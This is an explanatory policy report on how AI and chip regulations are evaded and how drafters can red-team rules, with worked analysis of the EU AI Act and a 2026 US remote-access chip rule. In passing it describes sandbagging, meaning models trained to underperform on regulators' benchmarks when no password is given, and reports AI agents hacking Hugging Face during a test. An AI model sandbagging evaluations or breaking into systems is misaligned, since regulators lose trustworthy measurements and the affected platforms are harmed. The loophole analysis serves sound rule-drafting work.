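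OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of them, and the share was higher in countries without legal access than in countries with it.

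Scientists who don't write in their first language have more reason to use ChatGPT, which could explain the gap. But the gap remained when the study compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. The method is indirect, and a Chinese scientist's co-author in Canada may have used ChatGPT to polish the paper. Still, this is the strongest evidence that people get around geographic limits on an AI service in large numbers. The scientists were highly motivated and had technical skills, and the study doesn't show how much they would have used ChatGPT with unrestricted access.

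### Open-weight models as an outlet

A user who loses access to a hosted service may be able to run a model without any provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them no matter what the developer or a regulator does later.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the parameters of its R1 model, so Italians could still download them or use R1 through another company that ran it on its own servers.

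Whether this kind of leakage does harm depends on what the rule is for. The Italian authority was worried about personal data going to DeepSeek. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so local use protects that data better than the original service does. If a rule is meant to stop a model from helping people make weapons or fake nude pictures, local use is worse, because a user with the parameters can train the safeguards away.

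Hardware limits how many people can take this route. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each need 671 gigabytes of memory. Even a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has only 640. DeepSeek released much smaller versions that run on a laptop, but they are far less capable. Most people who want the full model will therefore rent it from a hosting company, and a regulator can impose duties on the host if it operates within the regulator's jurisdiction. Image models are harder to regulate this way, since good ones run on a gaming computer.

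Companies may choose open-weight models because the models are cheap, because they can adapt them, or because they don't want to send their data to anyone else, so not all growth in the use of these models is leakage. Download counts don't show why a model was chosen, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. No study seems to have tested whether use of open-weight models rose when an AI rule took effect, and whether it rose mainly where the rule applied.

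Lawmakers sometimes exempt certain models from AI rules deliberately. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a business that switches to one may be using a more lightly regulated model without evading the law.

### Products that companies keep out of Europe

Companies can move activity out of a rule's reach too, as Chinese firms did by renting chips abroad. Since the AI Act also covers foreign providers, the surer way to escape is to keep the product out. American companies have done this several times, though usually for a limited period:

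- Google opened its Bard chatbot to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator.
- Apple released its Apple Intelligence features for iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its models that process images as well as text from the EU, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

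These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act itself, because the laws at issue were mostly about privacy and competition, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. There is also reason for some caution about the companies' explanations, because a firm that opposes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that translation or unfinished software may also have caused. But Google did launch Bard after changing its privacy controls, so the pressure seems to have delayed the product by two months and somewhat improved it.

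When a company withholds a product from a region, people there can sometimes still use it. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its image-processing models directly, but it made an exception for end users of products that contain them. This was a real loss for European developers, whom Meta had no duty to support, but European consumers could still use the models inside an American company's app, with that company responsible for the use instead of Meta.

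### Strict rules that spread

Leakage can also be negative. Suppose an EU rule leads a developer to remove a risky feature that 100 Europeans use. The developer also removes it for 200 people elsewhere, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Unregulated activity falls by 200, so the leakage rate is −200 / 100, or −200 percent.

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, in which companies apply one government's strict rule everywhere. She argued that this happens if the government's market is too large to give up, the government can enforce the rule, the rule's targets can't easily move, and separate versions are costly to make. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook instead moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary to its American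 company, which put them beyond the law's reach.

AI rules about what users see are unlikely to spread to other places by themselves, because companies can offer a separate version in each place. Pornhub could block whole states by internet address, and a chatbot can show a label or ask for proof of age in one country only. Rules about how a developer trains or tests a model have a better chance of spreading, because training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, and a dangerous ability that testers find in the European version is also present in every other version.

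Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the AI Act would spread in this way, especially among large American technology companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. The EU adopted the Act two years later, and the high-risk duties have been slow to take effect, so the prediction is still largely untested.

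The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models are further along, but the evidence does not establish that they have changed what companies do outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and they apply their safety frameworks to models they sell around the world. However, all three had published such frameworks by May 2024, before the Act was in force. To credit the EU, one would need evidence that the companies added tests or safeguards because of the Act and kept them for customers outside Europe.

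## How is a draft AI rule searched for loopholes before it is adopted?

Before a rule takes effect, drafters can read it as a hostile lawyer or engineer would and look for ways around it. This structured search for weaknesses is called policy red-teaming, after the security practice in which a "red team" attacks its own organisation's defences to test them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier compares loopholes in law to vulnerabilities in software, and tax lawyers and accountants to "black-hat" hackers, who look for flaws in order to exploit them. But law differs from software in at least two ways. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than three years to act on chips rented abroad. Also, a computer runs flawed code exactly as written, whereas a court can reject a reading of a law that would defeat its purpose, so anyone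 who relies on a legal loophole risks losing in court.

Yew and colleagues cite Schneier's comparison. They also cite an early use of the method on AI law, Neil Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), which examined California's SB 1047. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody could compare the red team's findings with what developers did under it.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

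Yew and colleagues sort the ways a firm could respond to the EU AI Act by the part of the law it would target. A firm outside the Act's *scope* has no duties under it. A firm that qualifies for an *exemption* avoids some or all of those duties, and one that gets its product into a less regulated *category* has fewer duties.

Their main example of a loophole in the Act's scope is a human "veneer". The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a firm could have an employee approve each output and argue that the system no longer acts independently. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the employee might approve almost everything and the risk would barely change. But the firm's argument looks weak, because the Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. A system that only advises people therefore seems to be covered.

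In a second version, which is harder to dismiss, a firm runs its system outside the EU, has an employee there read the output, and sends only her decision to a European customer. The Act covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their system's output, but the firm could argue that its customer received a human decision instead. A court might still reject this argument, since the Act's preamble cites preventing circumvention as a reason for covering foreign firms.

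Yew and colleagues identify a possible loophole in the Act's exemption for AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company could move commercial work into its research division, publish little of value, and later let datasets or models "leak" into products. The Act would still cover the finished product, so the company would mainly gain freedom during development.

Categories matter because the Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, including many used in education, than for even the riskiest general-purpose models. A company with a tool for schools could present it as a general-purpose model that is also useful to teachers. Yew and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening. However, a company that sells a chatbot to schools may call it general-purpose because that description is accurate.

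Rules also categorize firms by role. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the heavier duties of a provider. A business could adapt the system with written prompts instead of further training and argue that this was not a substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

### Three tests for a finding

Yew and colleagues include a response in their taxonomy only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and is economically rational, meaning it benefits the firm compared with ordinary compliance.

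The first test excludes smuggling and false reports. It also fits poorly with one of Yew and colleagues' own examples, "sandbagging", which they compare to the illegal devices that Volkswagen installed to lower its cars' emissions during tests. They suggest that developers might train a model to do badly on the benchmarks that regulators use to identify systemic risk. Researchers have shown that this is possible, by training models to change their performance when a prompt contains a password.

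The second test excludes firms that respond as the lawmakers hoped, for example by making a system less dangerous so that it belongs in a lower category. This test is harder to apply when a law has more than one aim. The AI Act is meant to promote innovation as well as protect health, safety and rights. A start-up that publishes its model to qualify for the open-source exemption may promote innovation but weaken those protections.

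The third test needs numbers. Suppose a firm sells a tool that scores 50,000 job applications a year, and could add a human veneer by paying someone €30 an hour to spend a minute on each. That would cost

50,000 / 60 × €30 = €25,000 a year.

If compliance costs €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, the veneer's total cost stays lower for the first 16 years. For a tool that scores 5 million applications, the veneer would cost €2.5 million a year, so complying would be cheaper. The volumes and wages are invented, and the comparison leaves out the yearly costs of compliance, but a veneer clearly suits small products better than large ones.

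Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documentation of avoision of the AI Act when they wrote, because the law was so new. They argue from precedents in other fields instead:

- *Scope:* When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified.
- *Exemptions:* Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules.
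- *Categories:* Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it would count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks.

These cases show that all three kinds of response have happened, but not how common they are, because Yew and colleagues chose them as examples of success and did not count the laws that nobody got around. In one of their other precedents, several defendants in American patent cases unsuccessfully claimed a research exemption for work that brought in revenue.

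### A procedure in six steps

A red team can use the taxonomy to choose where to look for loopholes in a draft rule, but it also needs a way to decide which findings matter and what to do about them. One workable procedure has six steps.

1. *State the purpose without using the rule's own terms.* If a team says that a chip rule is meant to stop exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, then a chip with a TPP of 4,799 can't defeat it. If the purpose is to limit a country's ability to train powerful models, that chip might.
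2. *List the actors and what each would save.* The list should include suppliers and intermediaries, who may have more to gain than the firms the drafters had in mind.
3. *Search definition by definition.* For every defined term, number, date and exemption, the team asks what is the cheapest change that would put each actor on the better side of it.
4. *Rank the findings by gain and harm.* A response that saves a firm a lot and ruins the rule's purpose comes first. One that saves a lot but does little harm can often wait.
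5. *Propose a repair,* in actual legal wording. "Close the loophole" is too vague to attack.
6. *Attack the repair.* New wording has its own definitions and limits, so the team repeats the third step on it.

The team can stop when closing the remaining gaps would do more harm than leaving them open. For export controls, it should drop the first of the three tests and include unlawful responses, because the same buyer can often choose between a lawful route and smuggling.

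### Language models as loophole finders

The third step is slow because a long rule has many definitions, and a loophole may depend on how two of them interact. Software could help. In *Shelter Check* (2022), the tax scholar Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed an AI system that would search tax law for ways to minimise tax, so that officials could find them before taxpayers did.

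In their own early tests, reported in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to apply sections of the American tax code to short descriptions of people's affairs. It beat the best earlier results but made clear errors. It also did poorly on easy questions about simple statutes that the researchers had made up, which it could not have seen in training. This is a reason for caution in red-teaming, because a draft rule is also a new text. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2023), by John Nay and colleagues, found that each new OpenAI model answered tax questions better than the last, but that even GPT-4 did not reach the level of an expert tax lawyer.

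Models have improved a lot since 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The tests measured whether a model applies a law correctly, which is necessary for finding loopholes but is a different task. Neither test measured how often a model searching for loopholes reports one that doesn't exist.

False alarms could be a serious problem because real loopholes are rare. Suppose a draft has 500 combinations of clauses worth checking, 10 of which contain a loophole. A model finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 490, which is 49. It classifies 449 of the 500 combinations correctly, or about 90 percent, but only 8 of its 57 warnings, or 14 percent, are real.

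Even this invented model could be worth using. If a lawyer needs two hours to check each combination, checking the 57 warnings takes 114 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole draft. But she would miss two loopholes, and might miss more if a long run of false alarms made her careless.

A red team could measure these rates by planting loopholes in invented rules. Old rules with famous loopholes would be a poor test because a current model has probably read about them. For example, it could report that Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its chips to get around the October 2022 export rule, even if it couldn't find new loopholes.

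### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS's rule on chips rented abroad is a good one to try the procedure on because the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency considers changes, so companies already have reason to start adapting.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. This section uses "restricted companies" to mean companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

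"Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the chips' individual ratings, and the limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Each H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, which is a fairly typical share, 750 H100s running for a year provide

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk. A restricted company willing to wait a year could therefore train a fairly large model on rented chips without exceeding the limit.

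In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security first says the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to *train* advanced models. It later says the rule denies them computing power for training *or running* such models. How serious some of the gaps are depends on which of these is the rule's purpose.

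Restricted companies want computing capacity. Data-centre operators, especially in Southeast Asia, want to keep these companies as customers, and chip suppliers want to keep selling to the operators. Companies from other countries could act as intermediaries for a fee. An operator with no restricted customers mainly wants to avoid paperwork.

### Responses that BIS anticipated

BIS has blocked many of the obvious ways around the rule. A restricted company can't escape it by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule applies based on the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a foreign customer that uses the data centre to train models for a restricted company, or that provides models to one.

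Splitting the chips between sites doesn't work if the sites are "linked data centres". Holland & Knight describe these as separate sites connected physically or digitally to form a single pool of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the term includes sites that balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

An operator could also buy chips for local customers and later rent them to a restricted company. The operator would then need authorisation, and the National Law Review notes that suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement when they sell without a licence. A company also cannot avoid export controls by building the chips into a foreign product, because the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts products with only a small share of American content, does not apply.

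The last of these routes is moving to another country. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but the worldwide limit on serving restricted companies still applies to them. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list and threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

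The knowledge standard is meant to cover suppliers who deliberately avoid the facts. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from such avoidance. The rule also expects suppliers to get records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. Lawyers disagree about what happens if the data centre refuses to provide them. Holland & Knight and Katten say that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. According to the National Law Review and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the refusal is a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On the second reading, a supplier might try to resolve it with evidence from someone else, such as a signed statement from the data centre's main customer.

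### Responses that may still work

A company can split its chips more easily to run a finished model than to train a new one. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so separate sites doing one run would probably count as linked. But a company can put a copy of a finished model at each of ten sites, each with a different operator, and send each user to one of them. The company, not the operators, would be balancing the workload, and it isn't clear whether that links the sites. If it doesn't, the company could use 7,500 H100s in total.

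Another limit, described in the rule's preamble, makes this harder. BIS says its older controls already cover chips exported to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. A company that rents 600 H100s at a site with 1,000 is under the 12 million limit but over the 50% limit. To stay within both limits at ten sites, it would need sites with at least 1,500 H100s each.

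The exemption for recommender systems is another possible loophole. A restricted company can rent any amount of capacity for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier files a report. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be *exclusively* designed and used for this purpose, and A&O Shearman note that the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A company that trained a chatbot on exempt chips would be breaking the rule, but an outsider would find it difficult to tell what the chips were being used for.

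But a company can benefit from the exemption without misusing the rented chips. Suppose a company has 20,000 H100-equivalents in China and uses half of them to run its recommender system. If it rents 10,000 abroad and moves the recommender system there, it can use all 20,000 at home to train language models. This passes all three of Yew and colleagues' tests. China's limits on sending user data abroad would restrict such a move, and a company that already serves its foreign users from foreign data centres has less to move.

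A company might also move its headquarters. The licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the customer checks cover ownership *or control* by people in China. Suppose a start-up moves its headquarters to Singapore while its controlling founders stay in Beijing. The checks should reveal this, but it is unclear whether the operator then needs a licence. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control.

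Open-weight models raise a similar question. If a Singaporean company trains a model on 5,000 H100s and publishes the parameters, Chinese companies can download them. BIS could argue that the Singaporean company is "providing" a model to a restricted company, but the rule would then cover almost any developer of open-weight models.

The next table ranks the main responses. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

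| Response | Gain to the restricted company | Harm to the rule's purpose | Treatment under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a foreign company to train a model | High | High | Covered |
| Move headquarters but keep control in China | High | High | Unclear |
| Run copies of a model at many separate sites | High | Medium | Unclear |
| Split one training run between sites | Medium | High | Covered if the sites are linked |
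| Download an open-weight model trained abroad | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
| Move recommender systems abroad to free chips at home | Medium | Medium | Allowed |
| Train for longer on 750 H100s | Low | Low | Allowed, unless the company uses over half of the site |

### Repairing one gap and attacking the repair

The rule's treatment of companies that run a model at many sites illustrates the last two steps. The simplest repair is to count everything a restricted company rents worldwide, whether or not the sites are linked. This repair is easy to attack because an operator in Malaysia can't see what its customer rents in Brazil. The operator would have to trust the customer's word, and the supplier could truthfully say that it had no knowledge of a breach.

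A better fix would require each operator to report any restricted customer with more than 1.2 million TPP, or about 75 H100s, so that BIS could add up the totals. A company that wanted to use 7,500 H100s without being reported would then need a hundred sites instead of ten. It could still conceal its use through intermediaries, and some operators might refuse to report or be unable to under local confidentiality laws. The fix would make evasion much more expensive but wouldn't stop it. Whether it is worth the extra reporting depends on how much BIS cares about running models as opposed to training them, so the rule's purpose has to be settled first.

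### Questions for the comment period

Lawyers have found several other points that BIS could clarify before it makes the rule final.

- *Does the limit apply to each company or to all of them together?* The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Ten unrelated restricted companies with 500 H100s each at one site would be under the limit on the first reading and far over it on the second.
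- *Which existing arrangements get the 90-day transition period?* Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) considers this unclear. A&O Shearman point out that the transition provision refers to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining it, though they expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP.
- *What is remote access?* WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the term.

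The first question is probably the most valuable to a red team, because an operator that likes the first reading has a strong reason to adopt it without telling anyone.

According to the preamble, an existing data centre that keeps serving restricted companies without a licence faces "future export restrictions". This penalty is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but a much weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants, at least until those chips wear out or become obsolete.

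WilmerHale raises a more basic problem, which is that BIS may lack the authority to regulate remote access to computing capacity. BIS used to advise that providing this capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it may have doubted that it already had that power. An operator could therefore challenge the rule in court. A red team that looked only for clever readings of definitions would miss this response, although a court challenge could defeat much more of the rule than any such reading.

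### Objections to red-teaming

A published list of loopholes can teach people to use them. Large companies probably learn little from such a list, because they already pay lawyers to read new rules closely. By 1 December 2026, at least six law firms had published analyses of the remote-access rule, covering its exemptions and unclear terms. Smaller companies are more likely to learn something new from the list.

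The risk also depends on whether anyone fixes the problem. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it only after the company has had time to repair it. A red team can do the same with a draft rule, though this is harder once the rule is open for public comment. BIS lets commenters keep confidential business information out of the public record, but a loophole that anyone could find by reading the rule is unlikely to qualify. The worst outcome is to publicise a loophole and leave it open, as happened with chips rented abroad. Chinese companies probably learned nothing new about that loophole from BIS's published reply to the commenter who raised it, but the reply showed them that BIS had no remedy ready.

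Another objection is that a red team finds only what its members can imagine. Lawyers who read the October 2023 chip rule might not have asked about memory bandwidth, the strong point of Nvidia's H20. A team with a chip engineer would have been more likely to ask. Yew and colleagues deliberately leave lobbying and attempts to influence technical standards out of their taxonomy, so a team that followed it too closely would miss those responses too.

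There is a way to estimate how much a search has missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to count bugs. Two teams search the same draft without talking to each other. If the first finds *a* loopholes, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, then

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 12 loopholes and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different loopholes between them, so about 4 remain. The formula assumes that every loophole is equally easy to find and that the teams' findings are independent. Real teams tend to find the same easy loopholes and miss the same hard ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Using two groups of lawyers from similar firms, or two copies of the same language model, would therefore make the draft rule look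 safer than it is.

Some loopholes may not be worth closing. Yew and colleagues note that loopholes may be inherent in written law and can lead to socially useful innovation. A drafter who closes every gap may also write a rule that covers people it was never meant to target. For example, BIS's language on providing models to restricted companies stops a Chinese company from hiding behind a foreign developer, but it could also require a licence for chips used by a French developer that sells a translation model to a Chinese hotel chain.

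## What can exercises and simulations show about responses before they happen?

A red team can list many ways around a draft rule, but a different kind of test is needed to find out which ones firms would choose and what they would do after the regulator reacted. In such a test, people, simple programs or language models play the firms. Analysts can also estimate, without players, how much activity could avoid the rule by each route.

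### Role-play exercises

Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented AI policy games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between AI projects. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices and can keep their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

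Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. AI companies arranged only four of the games, so most of the people who played the role of a company probably didn't work for an AI company.

Players who ran companies tended to stress safety to governments and often neglected it internally. Deception was common. For example, one team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. This is evasion in the sense used here, and it suggests that a treaty is fragile if nobody can verify compliance.

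The games are weaker evidence that real firms would behave this way. They reward teams for winning and offer secret actions as a standard move. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that policy usually lagged behind. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They had filled in post-game reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The study leaves out games with a "policy tree", a 2023 addition that reflects research on how to govern advanced AI and would be more useful for testing a particular rule.

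The facilitators say that running the games made them more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more convinced that China and the West need an agreement that protects each government's autonomy.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. Girven, a member of its team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios in a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs in which players act as the US president's top security officials during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness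 rather than prediction. These exercises can show how a government might handle a crisis, but not how a developer would respond to an audit rule.

In an exercise to test a rule, people who know the business, such as former compliance officers and chip salespeople, would play the firms. Different groups would play the same scenario with and without the rule, and responses that appear only with the rule might be adaptations to it. The game would also need several rounds, because the second response can matter more than the first. For example, Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its chips after the October 2022 export rule, and designed the H20 only after the government restricted those modified chips too.

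Role-play is better at discovering responses than at showing that they are unlikely, because few organisers can run an exercise many times. If a response never appears in four independent runs, it could still occur in up to 53 percent of all possible runs, since four runs would all miss a response that common about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). After 43 runs without it, the limit would be about 7 percent.

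The result also depends on who judges the moves. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tests language models as judges in an exercise based on a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The roles include the lab, a regulator and rival labs. The judge sets a difficulty and a modifier for each move, and the move succeeds if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. With a modifier of 2, a move succeeds 55 percent of the time at a difficulty of 12, but 40 percent of the time at a difficulty of 15. The players follow a fixed script, which makes judges easier to compare but prevents firms from adapting to rulings.

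### Programmed firms that learn

In agent-based simulation, programs play the firms, so a computer can run a game thousands of times. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses this method to study what happens when a regulator makes a rule clearer and machine-readable. The simulation does not model a particular industry.

Each simulated market has 80 firms, and each firm repeatedly chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. In between are options such as testing the boundary and shifting to a loophole. The firms learn by trial and error with a standard method called Q-learning. A firm keeps a score *Q* for each strategy in each situation and updates it after every choice:

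new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*).

Here α sets how fast the firm learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives future rewards. The reward is profit minus the costs of compliance, expected penalties, strategy changes and reputational damage. Firms also copy profitable competitors, more often when the rule is clear.

The main outcome is the share of firms just inside the legal line. If θ is the legal limit on risk and *r* is the risk a firm actually takes, the firm counts when

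0 ≤ θ − *r* ≤ 0.045.

The limit starts at 0.58, so at first these firms have risks between 0.535 and 0.58. The simulation ran 30 times under each of five regimes, with a different random seed each time. The table gives averages over the last 30 percent of each run.

| Regime | Share just inside the line | Share over the line | Consumer harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 |
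| Clear rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, routinely updated | 0.409 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, regulator that learns | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.183 |
| Clear rule, random audit margins and outcome check | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 |

A clearer rule moved more firms up to the line and more firms over it. Routine updating reduced violations and harm but barely changed the share of firms just inside the line, because firms found the new line and moved up to it. The last regime added randomness to audits and started a review when consumers seemed to suffer harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. In matched runs, it cut the share just inside the line by 0.032. Removing the review raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179.

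The simulation also separates what firms do from what the regulator measures. A clear rule makes measurements more precise, so the measured share just inside the line rose from 0.281 to 0.403. That increase of 0.122 is almost three times the actual increase of 0.044. A regulator that started measuring conduct more precisely when it introduced a rule could likewise see much more bunching than had occurred.

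The payoffs in He's model are all invented, and He claims to show a mechanism, not to estimate what real firms would do. Before penalties, the most careful strategy costs a firm 0.210 and open violation costs 0.018. Even in a variant with high penalties, simulated firms facing the clear, fixed rule chose open violation 48.5 percent of the time, which would be an extraordinary failure of enforcement in a real market. The model also assumes that clarity speeds up adjustment and copying and increases the harm from loopholes, so part of the result follows from the assumptions. When clarity only made measurement more precise, the share just inside the line was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when clarity had all its assumed effects.

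The result also depends on the definition of "just inside". With a band of 0.080 instead of 0.045, the random audits and outcome check no longer reduced the share. The reported p-values below 0.001 don't resolve any of these problems, because they measure random variation between runs. A researcher can make them smaller by running the program more times, however unrealistic the payoffs are.

### Game theory and language models as players

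Game theory can sometimes replace thousands of runs with a short calculation. Suppose a developer saves €2 million by skipping a required safety test and pays a €10 million fine if an inspector comes. An inspection costs the regulator €100,000, and catching a breach is worth €1 million to it. If the developer always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting to save money, and the developer would then start skipping tests. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both choose at random:

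probability of inspection = 2 / 10 = 20 percent

probability of skipping the test = 0.1 / 1 = 10 percent.

If the government doubled the fine to €20 million, the developer would still skip the test 10 percent of the time in the new equilibrium, because the regulator would inspect only 10 percent of the time instead of 20. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). It depends on a regulator that cuts inspections when they seem less necessary. If the regulator could commit to inspecting 20 percent of the time, skipping the test would lose the developer €2 million on average, so the developer would comply.

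*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, models regulators, AI developers and users as players who gradually copy the strategies that work best for others. In the model, effective regulation lasts only if regulators gain from it, for example because the government rewards good enforcement or because users trust AI only when regulators do their job.

In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Alessio Buscemi and colleagues had language models make the choices. The models trusted one another less and broke the rules more than the purely game-theoretic players did, and the results varied by model. The experiment can't establish which kind of player is closer to a real company, because the researchers chose the payoffs for both.

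*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models resemble the people they play by giving the models and 214 national security experts the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions. That would be a serious flaw in a test of an export rule, where a cautious chip maker and a reckless reseller should behave very differently. However, the models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at playing a character.

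*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) assesses AI policies by combining language models' estimates of how much harm each would prevent, experts' estimates of its cost, and the public's preferences. Only a few cheap and popular policies pass when the three count equally, but many more pass when preventing harm counts most. Errors in the simulation therefore matter most to officials who give the most weight to preventing harm, and such errors are likely if the simulated developers can't adapt to the policy.

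### Estimating smuggling route by route

In a pathway model, which has no players, the analyst describes each route around a rule and multiplies its estimated capacity by its estimated odds of success. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird's *AI chip smuggling into China* used this method to estimate smuggling through two routes in 2025. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* summarised and extended the work later that month.

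The larger route uses real cloud companies as fronts. Grunewald and Aird assumed about two of them, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80 percent to China, with 2 percent lost on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips.

The full simulation, which draws each number from a range, gives 14,000.

The other route uses shell companies. The model has 21 Nvidia distributors, a 60 percent chance that each one sells to smugglers at any given time, 1.7-fold growth in the number of distributors, three shell companies per distributor and 100 chips per shell company a year. Multiplying these gives about 6,300 chips after losses, but the published estimate is 1,500, so the central values alone don't explain the estimate.

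| Forecast for 2025 | Central estimate (chips) | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10–190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900–210,000 | 33% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150–200,000 | about 20% |

The overall judgement is lower than the cloud-front estimate partly because Grunewald and Aird had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. The judgement applies only if people with at least tacit backing from the Chinese state attempt large-scale smuggling and governments take no new measures against it.

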